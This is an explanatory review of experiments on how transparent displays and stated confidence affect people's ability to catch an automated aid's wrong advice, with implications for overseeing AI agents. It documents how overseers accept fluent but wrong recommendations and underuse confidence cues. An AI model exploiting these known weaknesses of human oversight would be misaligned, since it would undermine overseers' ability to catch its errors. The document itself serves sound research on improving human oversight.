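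A later article leaves it unclear which conditions were tested. *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) lists a display of the basic plan, one that adds reasoning and one that adds uncertainties, with no separate step for projections. That sequence resembles the experiment by Mercado and colleagues more than the follow-up described in 2017. Whichever account is right, comparing those three displays cannot show what a forecast adds. The article reports better performance with the fuller displays and no significant rise in perceived workload, but slower responses.

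Participants made their best decisions when the display showed uncertainty, but they did not much like that display. In the follow-up experiment, ratings of usability and of trust in the aid's suggestions were highest when the display added projections, and usability ratings were lowest when it also added uncertainty. *Intelligent Agent Transparency*, a 2016 evaluation that included a focus group, also found better performance but lower usability when the interface showed uncertainty. A designer who relied on user ratings might therefore remove uncertainty from the display, even though it helped people make better decisions.

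### Convoys, foot soldiers and a robot squad member

Other experiments from the US Army's programme give less support to the idea that more disclosure is better. Julia Wright and colleagues had participants guide a convoy of crewed and uncrewed vehicles through a simulated city while watching for threats. An agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes and was right about two-thirds of the time. One group saw only the suggestion. A second group also saw a reason, such as dense fog in the area, and a third saw the suggestion, the reason and how old the report was, for example one hour.

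Seeing the reason for a suggestion made people less complacent. According to Bhaskara, they did not reject more correct suggestions, so the reason apparently made them better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, rather than just more suspicious. Adding the age of the report undid the benefit.

Participants probably didn't know what to do with the extra item. Fog reported an hour ago may have lifted or thickened, and they couldn't tell which from the message. *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect on Operator Workload* (2016), which reports on the same kind of convoy task, also attributes the extra effort and complacency in that group to ambiguous information. Bhaskara takes results like this as a sign that too much information can overwhelm an operator, but that seems doubtful here because the extra item was a single number.

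Participants' overall ratings suggested that their workload fell slightly as they saw more of the agent's reasoning, but psychophysical measures did not show the same drop. Questionnaires alone may therefore be an unreliable measure of workload. A display can feel easier to use without being less demanding, and someone who has stopped checking the agent may well report that the work was easy.

In a second convoy experiment, Wright and colleagues gave participants more information about their surroundings. The agent's reasons then had little effect on complacency, and differences between individuals mattered more. A reason like "dense fog" may be most useful to people who can't already see the conditions, although it is also harder for them to verify.

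The programme also tested adding a forecast to reasons, in an experiment where participants chose routes for a team of soldiers on foot. The forecast was a bar graph showing how each choice would affect the total resources needed for the mission. When the task included a robot with its own fuel and battery, participants who saw the forecast used more fuel than those who saw only the reasons, but less than those with the most basic display. Battery use did not differ. The fuel result is some evidence that adding a forecast can do harm. However, participants had no recommendation to accept or reject, so the experiment tested planning with a forecast, not catching an agent's mistakes.

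The Autonomous Squad Member, a robot, accompanied simulated soldiers along a route with obstacles. Participants watched it and answered questions about what it did when the simulation paused. In a 2016 experiment, Selkowitz and colleagues compared four displays. The first showed the robot's status, and each later display added one kind of information: its reasons, then its predicted use of resources, then its uncertainty. Red blocks showed the predicted use, and half-transparent blocks showed that the robot might use more.

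In the 2016 experiment, adding predicted outcomes to the reasons improved participants' answers about what would happen next and raised their trust. When uncertainty was also added, neither measure differed significantly from the other conditions. *The Effects of Agent Transparency on Human Interaction with an Autonomous Robotic Agent* (2015), an earlier experiment on supervising a robot, had found better-calibrated trust but no improvement in situation awareness. Participants in the 2016 experiment could not accept or reject anything, so it cannot show whether their better answers would have led to better interventions.

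In *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency for Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) wrote that performance in the programme's work on the squad robot and IMPACT consistently improved as agents became more transparent. Bhaskara, who also considered the convoy and foot-soldier experiments, concluded in the same year that the results were not clear-cut. Bhaskara's reading fits the evidence better. The IMPACT experiments support the programme's claim, but in the other tasks the benefit of disclosing more depended heavily on which information the researchers added.

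### Reliable and unreliable aids

The Australian experiments test more directly what happens when the aid is usually right. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) divided 193 people among four conditions and gave each person 120 missions. Half worked with an aid that was right in 65% of missions, and half with one that was right in 90%. Within each half, some saw a display with a medium level of detail and others saw a more detailed one. After every mission, participants learned whether the aid had been right.

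The medium display showed which vehicle the aid considered better on each capability and the aid's final figures for both vehicles. The detailed display also showed how the aid had reached those figures. For example, if a storm added 14 minutes to a vehicle's journey but the aid added only 10, the map showed 14, and the detailed display put a storm symbol and the number 10 above the vehicle's bar in the chart. If the aid had missed the storm entirely, the chart had no storm symbol. With the medium display, participants had to calculate the right arrival time themselves and compare it with the aid's total.

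Gegoff and colleagues classed the detailed display as including SAT Level 3 because it showed the projected effects of the conditions. But the medium display already gave an arrival time that took those conditions into account, which is a projection in the ordinary sense. The detailed display added an explanation of how that time was calculated, so the experiment is best understood as a test of whether people catch more errors when they can inspect a calculation.

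The hit rate rose from 0.88 with the medium display to 0.94 with the detailed one, but there was no overall effect on correct rejections. With the 90% aid, people rejected 67% of its wrong recommendations with the medium display and 65% with the detailed one. They accepted about a third of the wrong plans even with the aid's working on the screen and the correct numbers on the map.

Participants with the detailed display and the 65% aid rejected 76% of the wrong plans. The statistical test found no interaction between the display and the aid's reliability, so the data do not establish that seeing the working helps people catch errors when they know the aid is poor. There is some evidence that, among participants with the detailed display, those with the more reliable aid rejected fewer of its errors.

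The detailed display had a stronger effect when the aid's advice was right. With the medium display, hit rates were lower for the 65% aid than for the 90% aid, and with the detailed display this gap disappeared. Gegoff and colleagues interpret the result as protection against disuse. However, they used an unusually strict definition of a hit, which required participants to choose Plan A and also say correctly whether the aid's information was accurate. The aid sometimes made a mistake too small to change which plan was better, so some of the misses with the medium display may have come from people who accepted the right plan but overlooked a harmless error. If so, the detailed display helped people notice some harmless errors but not the errors that led to a wrong recommendation.

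Participants also reached correct decisions faster with the detailed display, in 13.5 seconds on average compared with 18.0. They may have used the added detail mainly to save time. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people with a reliable aid checked the display less closely. However, they did not track eye movements, so they could not tell whether people ignored the evidence or looked at it and misunderstood it.

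### Letting people choose how much to see

People who ignore details that are always displayed might read details they have asked for. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, tested this idea in two experiments with an aid that was right in 80% of missions. The low display showed the plan and how much weight the aid gave to each capability. The high display also marked the better vehicle on each capability and showed the aid's figures and how it calculated them.

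In the first experiment, 73 people completed 150 missions: 50 with the low display, 50 with the high display and 50 in which they chose between the two. In each mission, participants looked at the map for six seconds before the aid gave its advice. They rated how difficult the mission looked, and in the third set they then chose a display. Some missions were high-risk, meaning a wrong answer cost participants more of their bonus.

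People chose the high display in only 39% of the missions, even though it did not delay them or clutter the screen. Twelve of the 73 never chose it and four always did. People tended to choose it for missions that looked hard. On average, they rated the difficulty of those missions 5.5 out of 10, compared with 3.9 for missions where they kept the low display. The level of risk made no difference to their choice.

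Hits rose from 88% with the low display to 92% with the high one and 91% when people chose the display themselves. Correct rejections did not change significantly, though if anything they were best with the low display. Sensitivity was also unchanged, but response bias moved from −0.30 with the low display to −0.48 with the high one and −0.42 when people chose. People became more willing to accept advice but no better at judging it, the same pattern described earlier for fluent explanations.

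The intermixed displays and the six-second preview might have hidden a real benefit, so Tatasciore and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 people. They dropped the preview and gave each kind of display its own block of 50 missions. Participants chose the high display 43% of the time, and 21 of them never chose it. Again, hits rose but correct rejections did not. In the last block, people with the high display were more sensitive than those with the low display, which may mean they needed practice to use it well. When the researchers pooled these experiments with their earlier ones, the high display improved hits but not correct rejections.

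Tatasciore and colleagues report that in some earlier experiments, extra transparency made people so ready to agree with an aid that they rejected its wrong advice less often.

Letting people choose the level of detail did not help, perhaps partly because they asked for more when a mission looked hard. That makes sense for someone who wants help working out the answer, but to catch the aid's mistakes they needed the detail whenever the aid was wrong, which they could not know in advance. The aid could also be wrong on missions that looked easy, and people tended to keep the low-detail display for those missions.

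### When a projection helps someone find an error

Suppose only arrival time matters. The ground vehicle normally needs 22 minutes and the aircraft 26, but a storm on the ground vehicle's road adds 8 minutes, so the aircraft is the right choice. The aid does not account for the storm and recommends the ground vehicle.

If the display shows only the plan, the participant learns only that the aid recommends the ground vehicle. Adding projected arrival times, 22 minutes for the ground vehicle and 26 for the alternative, gives the participant a reason to agree. But the projections don't independently support the recommendation, because both come from the same mistake. Participants who have noticed the storm on the map can work out that the ground vehicle needs 30 minutes, and can see from the projection of 22 that the aid has missed something.

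A projection can therefore expose an error only if the overseer can compare it with something they know from elsewhere. Otherwise it is another argument for the advice. The same is true of reasons. An overseer who can see that the sky is clear can tell that "Activity in area: Dense Fog" is wrong, but if they cannot see the area, it only makes the advice more persuasive.

The overseer has to be able to make the comparison and then actually make it. In the Australian experiments, participants always could, because the map showed the correct numbers. But the detailed chart presented the aid's whole case in one place, with a green border marking the vehicle the aid rated better on each capability. When the aid had miscalculated, the border could surround the wrong bar. Participants could read the chart at a glance and accept the plan without going back to the map, which would explain why they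 decided quickly and scored more hits but made no more correct rejections. Because the aid's advice was correct 90% of the time, they would also have had little reason to go back.

Statements of uncertainty work differently because they do not argue for the plan. "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed" gives the participant a specific question to consider, and in the IMPACT experiments the participant might have received a message that addressed it. The aid was wrong because it lacked outside information, and the explanations it displayed were always accurate, as Bhaskara notes. The display could therefore direct people to missing information that they could supply. In the Australian experiments, the aid displayed no statements of uncertainty, and its mistakes also made the figures on the screen wrong.

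This difference could explain why Mercado and colleagues found a large gain in correct rejections while Gegoff and colleagues found none, but there are other possible explanations. The IMPACT aid was wrong more often than either of the Australian aids that were right at least 80% of the time, and the two groups used different charts and amounts of text. Also, if more doubts appeared beside wrong plans than beside right ones, participants could have learned to reject any plan with several faded icons, without thinking about fog.

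Stated doubts are also limited, because an agent that has overlooked a storm cannot list it as a source of uncertainty. Stated assumptions may be more revealing in such cases, because an agent can state an assumption without suspecting that it is false. For example, if the agent says it assumes a quick search, an operator who has just read that the missing man is hiding will see the problem.

None of these displays attached a percentage to the recommendation as a whole, which Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft tested separately in 2024.

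### What cumulative displays leave mixed together

The label on a display says little about what it contained. The table lists what each experiment actually added.

| Experiment | Starting display | Additions, in order | Could people accept or reject advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | Plan | Reasons; uncertainty | Yes |
| IMPACT follow-up, as Stowers and colleagues described it in 2017 | Plan and reasons | Projections; uncertainty and assumptions | Yes |
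| RoboLeader convoy | Suggested route change | Reason; age of the report | Yes |
| Squad robot, 2016 | Status | Reasons; projections; uncertainty | No |
| Gegoff and colleagues | Plan, comparison of vehicles and final figures | The working behind the figures | Yes |
| Tatasciore and colleagues | Plan and weights | Comparison, figures and working, all at once | Yes |

No participant in these experiments saw projections or uncertainty without also seeing reasons. Three optional layers on top of a plan allow eight displays, and the squad robot experiment, which had the longest sequence, tested four. If projections help only when people can also see the reasons behind them, a cumulative design will make projections appear to have a benefit that they would not have alone. It could also make a useful layer look worthless. For instance, once reasons have raised hits to 87%, uncertainty has little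 room to raise them further.

The experiments also changed the amount and format of information along with its content, as noted earlier for the vehicle planner's faded icons and text. The high display in the 2025 experiments showed both the aid's working and the green borders, and only the working gives people a way to find a mistake. The IMPACT researchers redesigned their charts between experiments, so comparing their results does not isolate the effect of projections either.

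The experiments provide much less data on correct rejections than on hits. Gegoff and colleagues' 90% reliable aid gave inaccurate information in only 12 of the 120 missions, and even then the recommended plan could be right. In each condition of the 2025 experiments, a participant saw 10 wrong recommendations and 40 right ones. With so few errors to catch, and so much variation in how people used the displays, a modest improvement in error detection could easily go unnoticed. Most participants were students with at most a few hours' practice, and Tatasciore and colleagues found that theirs were still improving during the experiment.

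Bhaskara noted in 2017 that nobody had tested the SAT report's idea of showing a hurried operator only the action and its projected outcome, and the Australian experiments did not include such a display. It would be risky if projections persuade people who cannot check them. An experimenter could test whether they do by giving everyone the same projections, some wrong, and letting only half the participants see the map.

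## Experiments on stated confidence

A statement that a whole recommendation is 60% likely to be right gives an overseer nothing specific to check, but it takes only a second to read and an agent can attach one to any output. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested whether such statements help people reject an automated aid's wrong advice, and whether they help more when the display also shows the aid's reasoning.

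### An aid that states its confidence

131 undergraduates did the Australian version of the vehicle task. Each completed 200 missions, with at most 25 seconds for each, and the aid was right in 75% of them. Half the missions used a simpler display, and half used one that added the aid's working and the projected effects of the weather. The two displays were much like the low and high displays in the 2025 experiments.

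Sixty-seven participants saw a label with every recommendation, stating whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. In training, they were told that "highly" meant 90% and "somewhat" meant 60%. The other 64 saw no label. In each block of 100 missions, the labels were distributed as follows.

| Label | Aid right | Aid wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Somewhat confident | 30 | 20 |
| Highly confident | 45 | 5 |

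The labels were therefore perfectly calibrated, though an agent's own estimates may well not be. Participants also learned after every mission whether the aid had been right. If stated confidence doesn't help under these conditions, poor calibration can't be the reason.

Tatasciore and colleagues thought the labels and the detailed display might work together. A "somewhat confident" label could prompt people to study the aid's calculation on the missions where a mistake was most likely. The detailed display might also keep people from accepting a wrong plan just because the aid was highly confident in it.

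| Display | Confidence label | Hits | Correct rejections | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less detailed | No | 85% | 72% | 1.79 | −0.23 |
| Less detailed | Yes | 87% | 72% | 1.83 | −0.27 |
| More detailed | No | 91% | 73% | 2.18 | −0.40 |
| More detailed | Yes | 91% | 73% | 2.13 | −0.39 |

The more detailed display raised hits from about 86% to 91% but did not change correct rejections. (One summary table in the paper swaps the two hit rates, but the text and the figures for the separate conditions agree on the order given here.) Sensitivity also rose, meaning that people became better at telling right plans from wrong ones. But they also became readier to accept plans, and the two changes cancelled out for wrong plans, so they caught no more errors. Going by the average rates in the groups without labels, if people had been no readier to accept plans than they were with the simpler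 display, they would have caught about 77% of the errors instead of 73%, and accepted about 89% of the right plans instead of 91%.

Adding the labels had no overall effect on hits, correct rejections, sensitivity, response bias, decision times, workload, trust or usability ratings. The only hint of an interaction between the labels and the detail was that the detailed display increased hits slightly less when labels were present (p = 0.05).

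The aid was of limited use to these participants. In 20 practice missions without it, they had picked the right vehicle about 83% of the time, so they were already more accurate than the aid. With the aid but no labels, they got about 82% right using the simpler display and about 87% using the detailed one. The practice missions are a rough baseline because they came at the start of a session, when participants were still learning. Still, the results mean that participants were in a good position to judge the plans for themselves, regardless of the label.

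### What the labels changed

Behaviour in the group that saw the labels differed clearly from one mission to the next, so the lack of an overall effect doesn't mean that people ignored them.

| Label | Hits | Correct rejections | d′ | c | Time to a correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat confident | 87% | 74% | 1.87 | −0.23 | 12.0 s |
| Highly confident | 91% | 64% | 1.80 | −0.53 | 10.3 s |

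People rejected more of the aid's plans, both right and wrong, when it was somewhat confident than when it was highly confident. This is a shift in response bias. Their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell right plans from wrong ones, did not differ significantly between the two confidence levels. In a block of 100 missions, people caught about 14.8 of the 20 errors labelled "somewhat confident" and 3.2 of the 5 labelled "highly confident", or about 18 of 25 in total. People without labels also caught about 18.

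People took 1.7 seconds longer over the less confident advice and reported a heavier workload. If they had spent the extra time finding the aid's mistakes, their sensitivity should have been higher on those missions. But the comparison could have missed a modest difference in sensitivity, because each person saw only five wrong plans per block with the "highly confident" label. Each of those plans changed the person's detection rate by 20 percentage points, and the standard correction for perfect scores counted someone who caught all five as having caught 90%.

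The detailed display didn't reliably protect people from confident mistakes. They rejected 62% of the highly confident wrong plans with the simpler display and 67% with the detailed one, and there was no statistical evidence that the detail altered the effect of the confidence label. People therefore missed about a third of these errors even when the miscalculation was on the screen. Tatasciore and colleagues note that an aid is liable to be wrongly confident when it has missed or can't access some piece of information.

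### When low confidence is a reason to reject advice

Suppose an overseer has only the label to go on and rejects every plan marked "somewhat confident". In a block of 100 plans, this stops 20 errors but throws out 30 right plans. Together with the 45 right plans accepted from the "highly confident" group, the overseer makes 65 correct decisions. Accepting every plan would have produced 75, because even the "somewhat confident" plans are right 60% of the time.

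Whether it makes the consequences worse depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the chance that the advice is right, M the cost of accepting a wrong item (misuse) and D the cost of rejecting a right one (disuse). Accepting the advice costs (1 − p) × M on average, and rejecting it costs p × D. Accepting is the cheaper choice when p is above the threshold

p* = M / (M + D)

| Cost of accepting a wrong item, compared with rejecting a right one | p* | Advice at 60% | Advice at 90% |
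|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.50 | Accept | Accept |
| 1.5 times | 0.60 | Either | Accept |
| 4 times | 0.80 | Reject | Accept |
| 9 times | 0.90 | Reject | Either |
| 19 times | 0.95 | Reject | Reject |

The difference between "somewhat" and "highly" confident therefore changes the decision only if a wrong acceptance is between 1.5 and 9 times as bad as a wrong rejection. For example, an agent might be 60% confident that it has found the right bank account for a payment. If recovering a misdirected payment takes four hours of work and looking up the account by hand takes one, the overseer should reject the suggestion.

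This probably explains much of the disagreement between the 2024 experiment and an older one with pilots. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested a neural-network aid that helped pilots detect and handle in-flight icing. Some pilots learned only how reliable the aid was overall, while others saw a continually updated display of its confidence. Those who saw the display had fewer stalls caused by icing and estimated the aid's accuracy better. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when that response wasn't working, a benefit that wouldn't show up in a count of accepted and rejected advice.

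As Tatasciore and colleagues note, that aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high but only 25% of the time when its confidence was low. At 25%, the advice falls below the threshold even if both mistakes are equally bad. Some pilots reported that they disagreed with all low-confidence advice. This was a good rule for that aid, although it made them reject the quarter of such advice that was right. The same rule would have done harm in the vehicle task, where the less confident advice was right 60% of the time.

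Participants in the vehicle task could combine the label with what they saw on the map. If the two mistakes cost the same, signal detection theory puts the best cut-off for accepting advice at

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a person with a d′ of 2, about the average in this experiment, the best c is −0.55 when all they know is that the aid is right 75% of the time. With labels, it is −0.20 for "somewhat confident" advice and −1.10 for "highly confident" advice. The participants' actual values were −0.23 and −0.53. They treated the less confident advice almost exactly as they should have, but they were much warier of the confident advice than a person aiming for the most correct decisions would be.

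Under the same model, even ideal use of the labels would have helped only a little. Without labels, a person with a d′ of 2 and the best possible cut-off gets about 87.3 of 100 decisions right and catches 17 of the 25 errors. With labels, the same person gets about 88.8 right and catches 18 errors. The model assumes that labels change only the person's cut-off, not their ability to judge a plan. An experiment of this size would probably not detect a gain of 1.5 decisions per 100.

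### Confidence as a guide to what to check

Stated confidence can help more when an overseer has time to check some of the work but not all of it. Suppose the overseer can check 50 of the 100 plans, and a check always reveals whether a plan is right. Fifty plans chosen at random will contain 12.5 errors on average, while the 50 that the aid labelled "somewhat confident" contain 20. If the overseer accepts the rest unchecked, checking at random leads to an average of 87.5 correct decisions, and checking the less confident plans leads to 95.

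A check is worth making when it takes less time than it is likely to save. If accepting a wrong plan wastes 10 minutes, accepting a plan at 60% confidence wastes 4 minutes on average, and accepting one at 90% wastes 1 minute. If each check takes 2 minutes, the overseer should check the plans at 60% and accept those at 90% unchecked. For 100 plans, half at each level, this takes 150 minutes in total, with 100 spent on checks and 50 lost to the five wrong plans accepted. Without confidence labels, the overseer would do best to check every plan, which would take 200 minutes, since accepting every plan would waste 250.

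These savings disappear when errors waste enough time. If accepting a wrong plan wasted 30 minutes, accepting even a plan at 90% confidence without checking it would waste 3 minutes on average, so the overseer should spend 2 minutes checking it. The labels could then at most help the overseer decide which plans to check first.

An overseer with time for 50 checks can still use stated confidence to choose what to check even if "60%" really means 70%, as long as most errors are in the less confident group. But an overseer who uses the number to decide whether to accept an unchecked payment needs it to be accurate, because the decision depends on whether it is above or below p*.

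The 2024 experiment gave people little opportunity to benefit in this way. They had 25 seconds for each mission, took about 11 on average to reach a correct decision, and had no other task. They could check every plan, so they had little need for help choosing which ones to check. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that stated confidence might matter more if people had a second task competing for their attention.

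### Alarms with more than two levels

Research on alarms has tested that situation. An ordinary alarm system either sounds or stays silent. Designers usually set it to react to weak evidence so that it misses as little as possible, but this causes many false alarms, and people start to ignore it. A likelihood alarm system grades its alerts by how likely they are to be real, for instance as yellow warnings and red alarms.

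Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, had 60 people check the quality of containers in a simulated chemical plant while also doing subtraction problems to order supplies. About 30% of the containers were faulty. For some participants, the system gave 68 identical alarms per 100 containers, 43% of them real. For others, it split the same 68 alerts into 16 red alarms, 88% of them real, and 52 yellow warnings, 29% of them real. Half of each group could also open a picture of the container's raw data, which showed for certain whether it was faulty.

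The people who could open the picture used the colours to decide when to open it. The group with identical alarms checked 92% of them. The group with two colours checked 92% of the yellow warnings but only 37% of the red alarms, and mostly repaired the container straight away when the alarm was red. Both groups made equally few mistakes with the containers, but the group with two colours completed more orders. The added information about likelihood saved them effort that they could put into the other task. It didn't improve their decisions about the containers, which were already good because they had a quick and conclusive check. Checking a software agent's work is often slower and less conclusive than looking at a picture.

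People who couldn't check the alarms made fewer wrong decisions when the alarms had two colours than when they had one. With two colours, they repaired 99% of the containers with a red alarm and 31% of those with a yellow warning, while people with one colour responded to about 70% of alarms.

An alert signals a fault, unlike the advice in the vehicle task. It resembles an agent's note to its overseer that a step may be faulty, and ignoring a true alert lets an error through. The results for people who could not check look less encouraging when judged by missed faults. They ignored 69% of the 52 yellow warnings, about 15 of which were real, so they would have missed roughly 10 faulty containers. The people with identical alarms ignored about 30% of them and would have missed about 9 of the 29 real faults. The second colour mainly reduced needless repairs, from about 27 to about 13 by the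 same estimate.

A second experiment found the same pattern directly. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014), 44 students used an ordinary system, one with two kinds of alert or one with three, and none could check the containers. Students with more kinds of alert made fewer wrong decisions overall because they made fewer needless repairs. The number of faulty containers they missed did not differ significantly between the systems. This time the extra kinds of alert didn't improve performance on the ordering task, perhaps because people with the ordinary system responded to fewer of its alarms than in the earlier experiment, which left them more time.

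When the system gave three kinds of alert, participants responded to all 16 red alerts, 12 of the 18 amber ones and 1 of the 34 yellow ones. About six of the yellow alerts were for faulty containers. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may have simplified the system by treating yellow like green. In that case, an ordinary alarm with a stricter setting might have worked just as well.

Ignoring the yellow warnings was also sensible given how the experiment paid participants. They lost two points for either a missed fault or a needless repair, so p* was 0.5, and a container with a yellow warning was 82% likely to be fine, well above that threshold. If they had lost ten times as many points for a missed fault as for a needless repair, p* would have been 0.91 and they should have repaired every one of these containers. Overseers may likewise ignore an agent's low-level warnings if most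 of the ones they see are harmless and the interface doesn't make clear which steps could do serious damage.

Not every experiment has found a benefit from additional levels. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) had student pilots do a task resembling flight control while watching for conflicts with other aircraft. They found no advantage for a three-level alert over a two-level one. Wiczorek and Manzey object that the levels in that study reflected the distance between aircraft, which indicates how urgent a conflict is more than how likely the alert is to be correct.

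### Numbers that people barely used

A label with two or three levels discards information, since 61% and 79% might both become "somewhat confident". Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, tested an aid that gave a finer measure. Participants judged whether an image of blue and orange dots contained more blue or more orange. The split averaged only 52 to 48. Before each image, the aid gave an answer, which was right 93% of the time. In two of the three experiments, the aid also rated how strong the evidence was, for example "Orange 2.14".

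The three experiments had 40, 37 and 36 participants, who each judged 100 images alone and 100 with the aid. Sensitivity here means the ability to tell blue images from orange ones, not right advice from wrong advice. The aid raised sensitivity by 0.48 and 0.58 in the two experiments with ratings and by 0.55 in the one without, so there was no evidence that the ratings helped.

Because of how the experimenters generated the ratings, an answer with rating r had a 1 / (1 + e^(−3r)) chance of being right. A rating of 0.2 meant a 65% chance, a rating of 1 meant 95%, and the 2.14 in the example meant 99.8%. A participant who understood this would have accepted the aid's answer almost without checking at 2.14 and relied mostly on their own eyes at 0.2.

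For someone who weighs both sources of evidence in the best way, and whose mistakes are independent of the aid's, the combined sensitivity is

d′ (combined) = √(d′ (person)² + d′ (aid)²)

Participants had a sensitivity (d′) of about 2 on their own and the aid had a d′ of 3, so together they could have reached about 3.6, or 96% correct. With only the aid's answers and the best possible cut-offs, they could have reached about 95%. They got about 90% right, less than the 93% they would have got by copying the aid every time.

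People leaned towards the aid's answer, but only about half as far as would have been best for an aid that accurate. The overall results came closest to a model in which people defer to an aid as often as it is right, here 93% of the time, and otherwise use their own judgement. But that model predicted much larger shifts in bias than people showed, so Bartlett and McCarley could not establish what strategy people were using.

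One possible explanation is that the rating scale was unfamiliar. Participants were told only that a higher rating meant the aid was more likely to be right, not that 1 was already a high value. But the same researchers later tried other formats, including percentages and odds such as 39:1, in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* (2019), and these made no difference to how well people used the aid. Participants in the vehicle task also knew exactly what their labels meant, yet they moved their cut-off only a third as far as they ideally should have.

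The problem seems to be worse with better aids. In *Leaving money on the table*, an experiment with 127 people, performance with an aid fell furthest short of the ideal when the aid was most reliable and the task was hardest, because people did not rely on the aid more as it became more useful. Underusing a weak aid makes less difference because it has less to offer. In Bartlett and McCarley's *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, aids that were right 85% or 96% of the time improved people's judgements, but one that was right 60% of the time did not. By the formula above, even perfect use of a 60% aid would raise the sensitivity of a person with a d′ of 2 only to about 2.06.

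These experiments suggest that people rely on aids too little, while those in which people accepted a third of an aid's wrong plans suggest that they rely on them too much. The findings differ because the first experiments judge people by their overall accuracy and the second by the errors they miss. Someone who used the 93% aid's bare answers to get the highest accuracy would accept nearly all of them and catch only about 38% of its errors. A person who loses accuracy in the dot experiments by overruling a good aid may therefore be the better overseer where missed errors do serious harm.

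### Words and percentages

Tatasciore and colleagues used words instead of percentages to save people the effort of interpreting numbers, and they cite earlier research in which people judged about equally well with either. They also recognized that people may not know where the boundaries between the categories lie, so they taught participants that "somewhat confident" meant 60%. Without that training, one person might have taken it to mean 50% and another 80%. With a wrong acceptance twice as bad as a wrong rejection (p* = 0.67), the first would have rejected such advice and the second would have accepted it.

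A language-model agent can express doubt in ordinary sentences, such as "this should work" or "I think this is the right file". An overseer usually hasn't been trained to interpret these phrases, and the agent may use the same phrase for different levels of doubt. Adding "please double-check this" to every item is as unhelpful as putting the same percentage beside every action, because the overseer can't tell which ones are more likely to be wrong.

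Overseers could work out what a phrase means by recording how often the work it accompanies turns out to be right, but this takes many cases. If 30 of 50 outputs with the same phrase were right, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 72%. That is enough to distinguish the phrase from one that means 90%, but not to tell whether the true rate is above or below a threshold of 67%. The participants in the vehicle task learned after every mission whether the aid had been right, whereas someone who approves an agent's work may not find out for weeks, or may hear only about the failures that caused trouble.

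## Reviews of the experiments and studies with professional operators

Most participants in the experiments described so far were students, and much of the evidence on wrong advice came from versions of one vehicle-management task. Several reviews cover a wider range of tasks, and a few experiments have tested transparent displays with professional operators.

### What the narrative reviews found

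*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews peer-reviewed experiments on safety-critical work. The experiments compared displays that disclosed more or less about an automated system, and measured situation awareness, workload or performance. The reviewers searched three databases for experiments published between 2000 and the start of 2021, and found 1,575 articles after removing duplicates. They kept 59 after reading titles and abstracts, and 17 after reading the full texts. The oldest of the 17 articles dates from 2014, and about half concern military tasks.

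They grouped the studies by what participants had to do.

| Participants' job | Studies | Situation awareness | Workload | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to the system's proposals | 6 | One study, whose two measures disagreed | No change | More correct decisions in three studies; mixed response times |
| Supervise the system and step in | 5 | Better or unchanged | Mostly lower, higher in one study | Mostly better, with one clear exception |
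| Only watch | 6 | Mixed | Mixed | One study, no effect |

Van de Merwe and colleagues concluded that transparency is promising for people who respond to proposals or supervise a system, and that it does not add to their workload. Only two of the 17 studies found a higher workload. In one, people looked at a squad robot's display for longer at a time. In the other, ratings of physical effort rose, which the experimenters attributed to the extra text participants had to read.

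Few of the 17 studies can show whether people catch a system's errors, because at most five measured the rejection of faulty proposals separately from overall performance. Three of the six studies with proposals found more correct rejections as well as more hits, and a fourth found no effect. A study of robot supervision found no change in either correct responses or correct rejections. The three favourable studies all used a vehicle-management task, two of them the IMPACT version. They belong to the same line of research as the experiments described earlier, so they don't show that the gain extends to other kinds of work.

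The reviewers also note that no study found less accurate decisions with a more transparent display, but overall accuracy can hide missed errors. The finding also depends on which studies were included. The review excluded technical reports, and its list of tasks does not include the RoboLeader convoy, where adding the age of a report undid the benefit of giving a reason.

Two smaller reviews from 2020 reached more cautious conclusions. Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft examined five experiments. According to van de Merwe and colleagues' summary, the review found emerging evidence that transparency helps people use automation accurately, but weaker evidence on situation awareness. Pupil size in one study suggested that transparency increased workload, and more transparency did not consistently improve performance. Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson also reviewed five experiments, including two from the first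 review, and judged the evidence for the main transparency models incomplete or inconclusive.

### Combining the results statistically

These reviews compare findings in words, largely by noting which studies found an improvement. This method can miss real effects when studies are small, and some of the 17 were very small, with sample sizes from 10 to 176. Suppose a fuller display improves performance by half a standard deviation, and every study compares two groups of 20 people. Each study would have only about a one-in-three chance of finding a statistically significant difference, so the reviews would record about two-thirds of them as "no effect".

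A meta-analysis avoids this problem by putting each study's result on a common scale, usually

effect size = (mean with fuller display − mean with simpler display) / standard deviation

and then averaging the effect sizes, with more weight on the more precise studies. Van de Merwe and colleagues could not do this because some of their studies reported full statistics and others almost none.

Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, part of a 2023 doctoral project at the University of Toronto, combined ten studies that measured task performance. The result did not justify concluding that transparency improves performance on average. It also did not show that transparency has no effect, since a real benefit could be too small or too variable for ten studies to establish. In a talk for TorCHI, a Toronto human-computer interaction group, Rajabiyazdi went further and saw little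 evidence that designers can apply transparency as a general principle. Different ways of applying it had led to contradictory results even in similar settings.

Researchers who work with the vehicle task read the evidence more favourably. They cite a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, and the narrative reviews, as a sign that more transparency can accompany more accurate use of automation without longer decision times or higher perceived workload.

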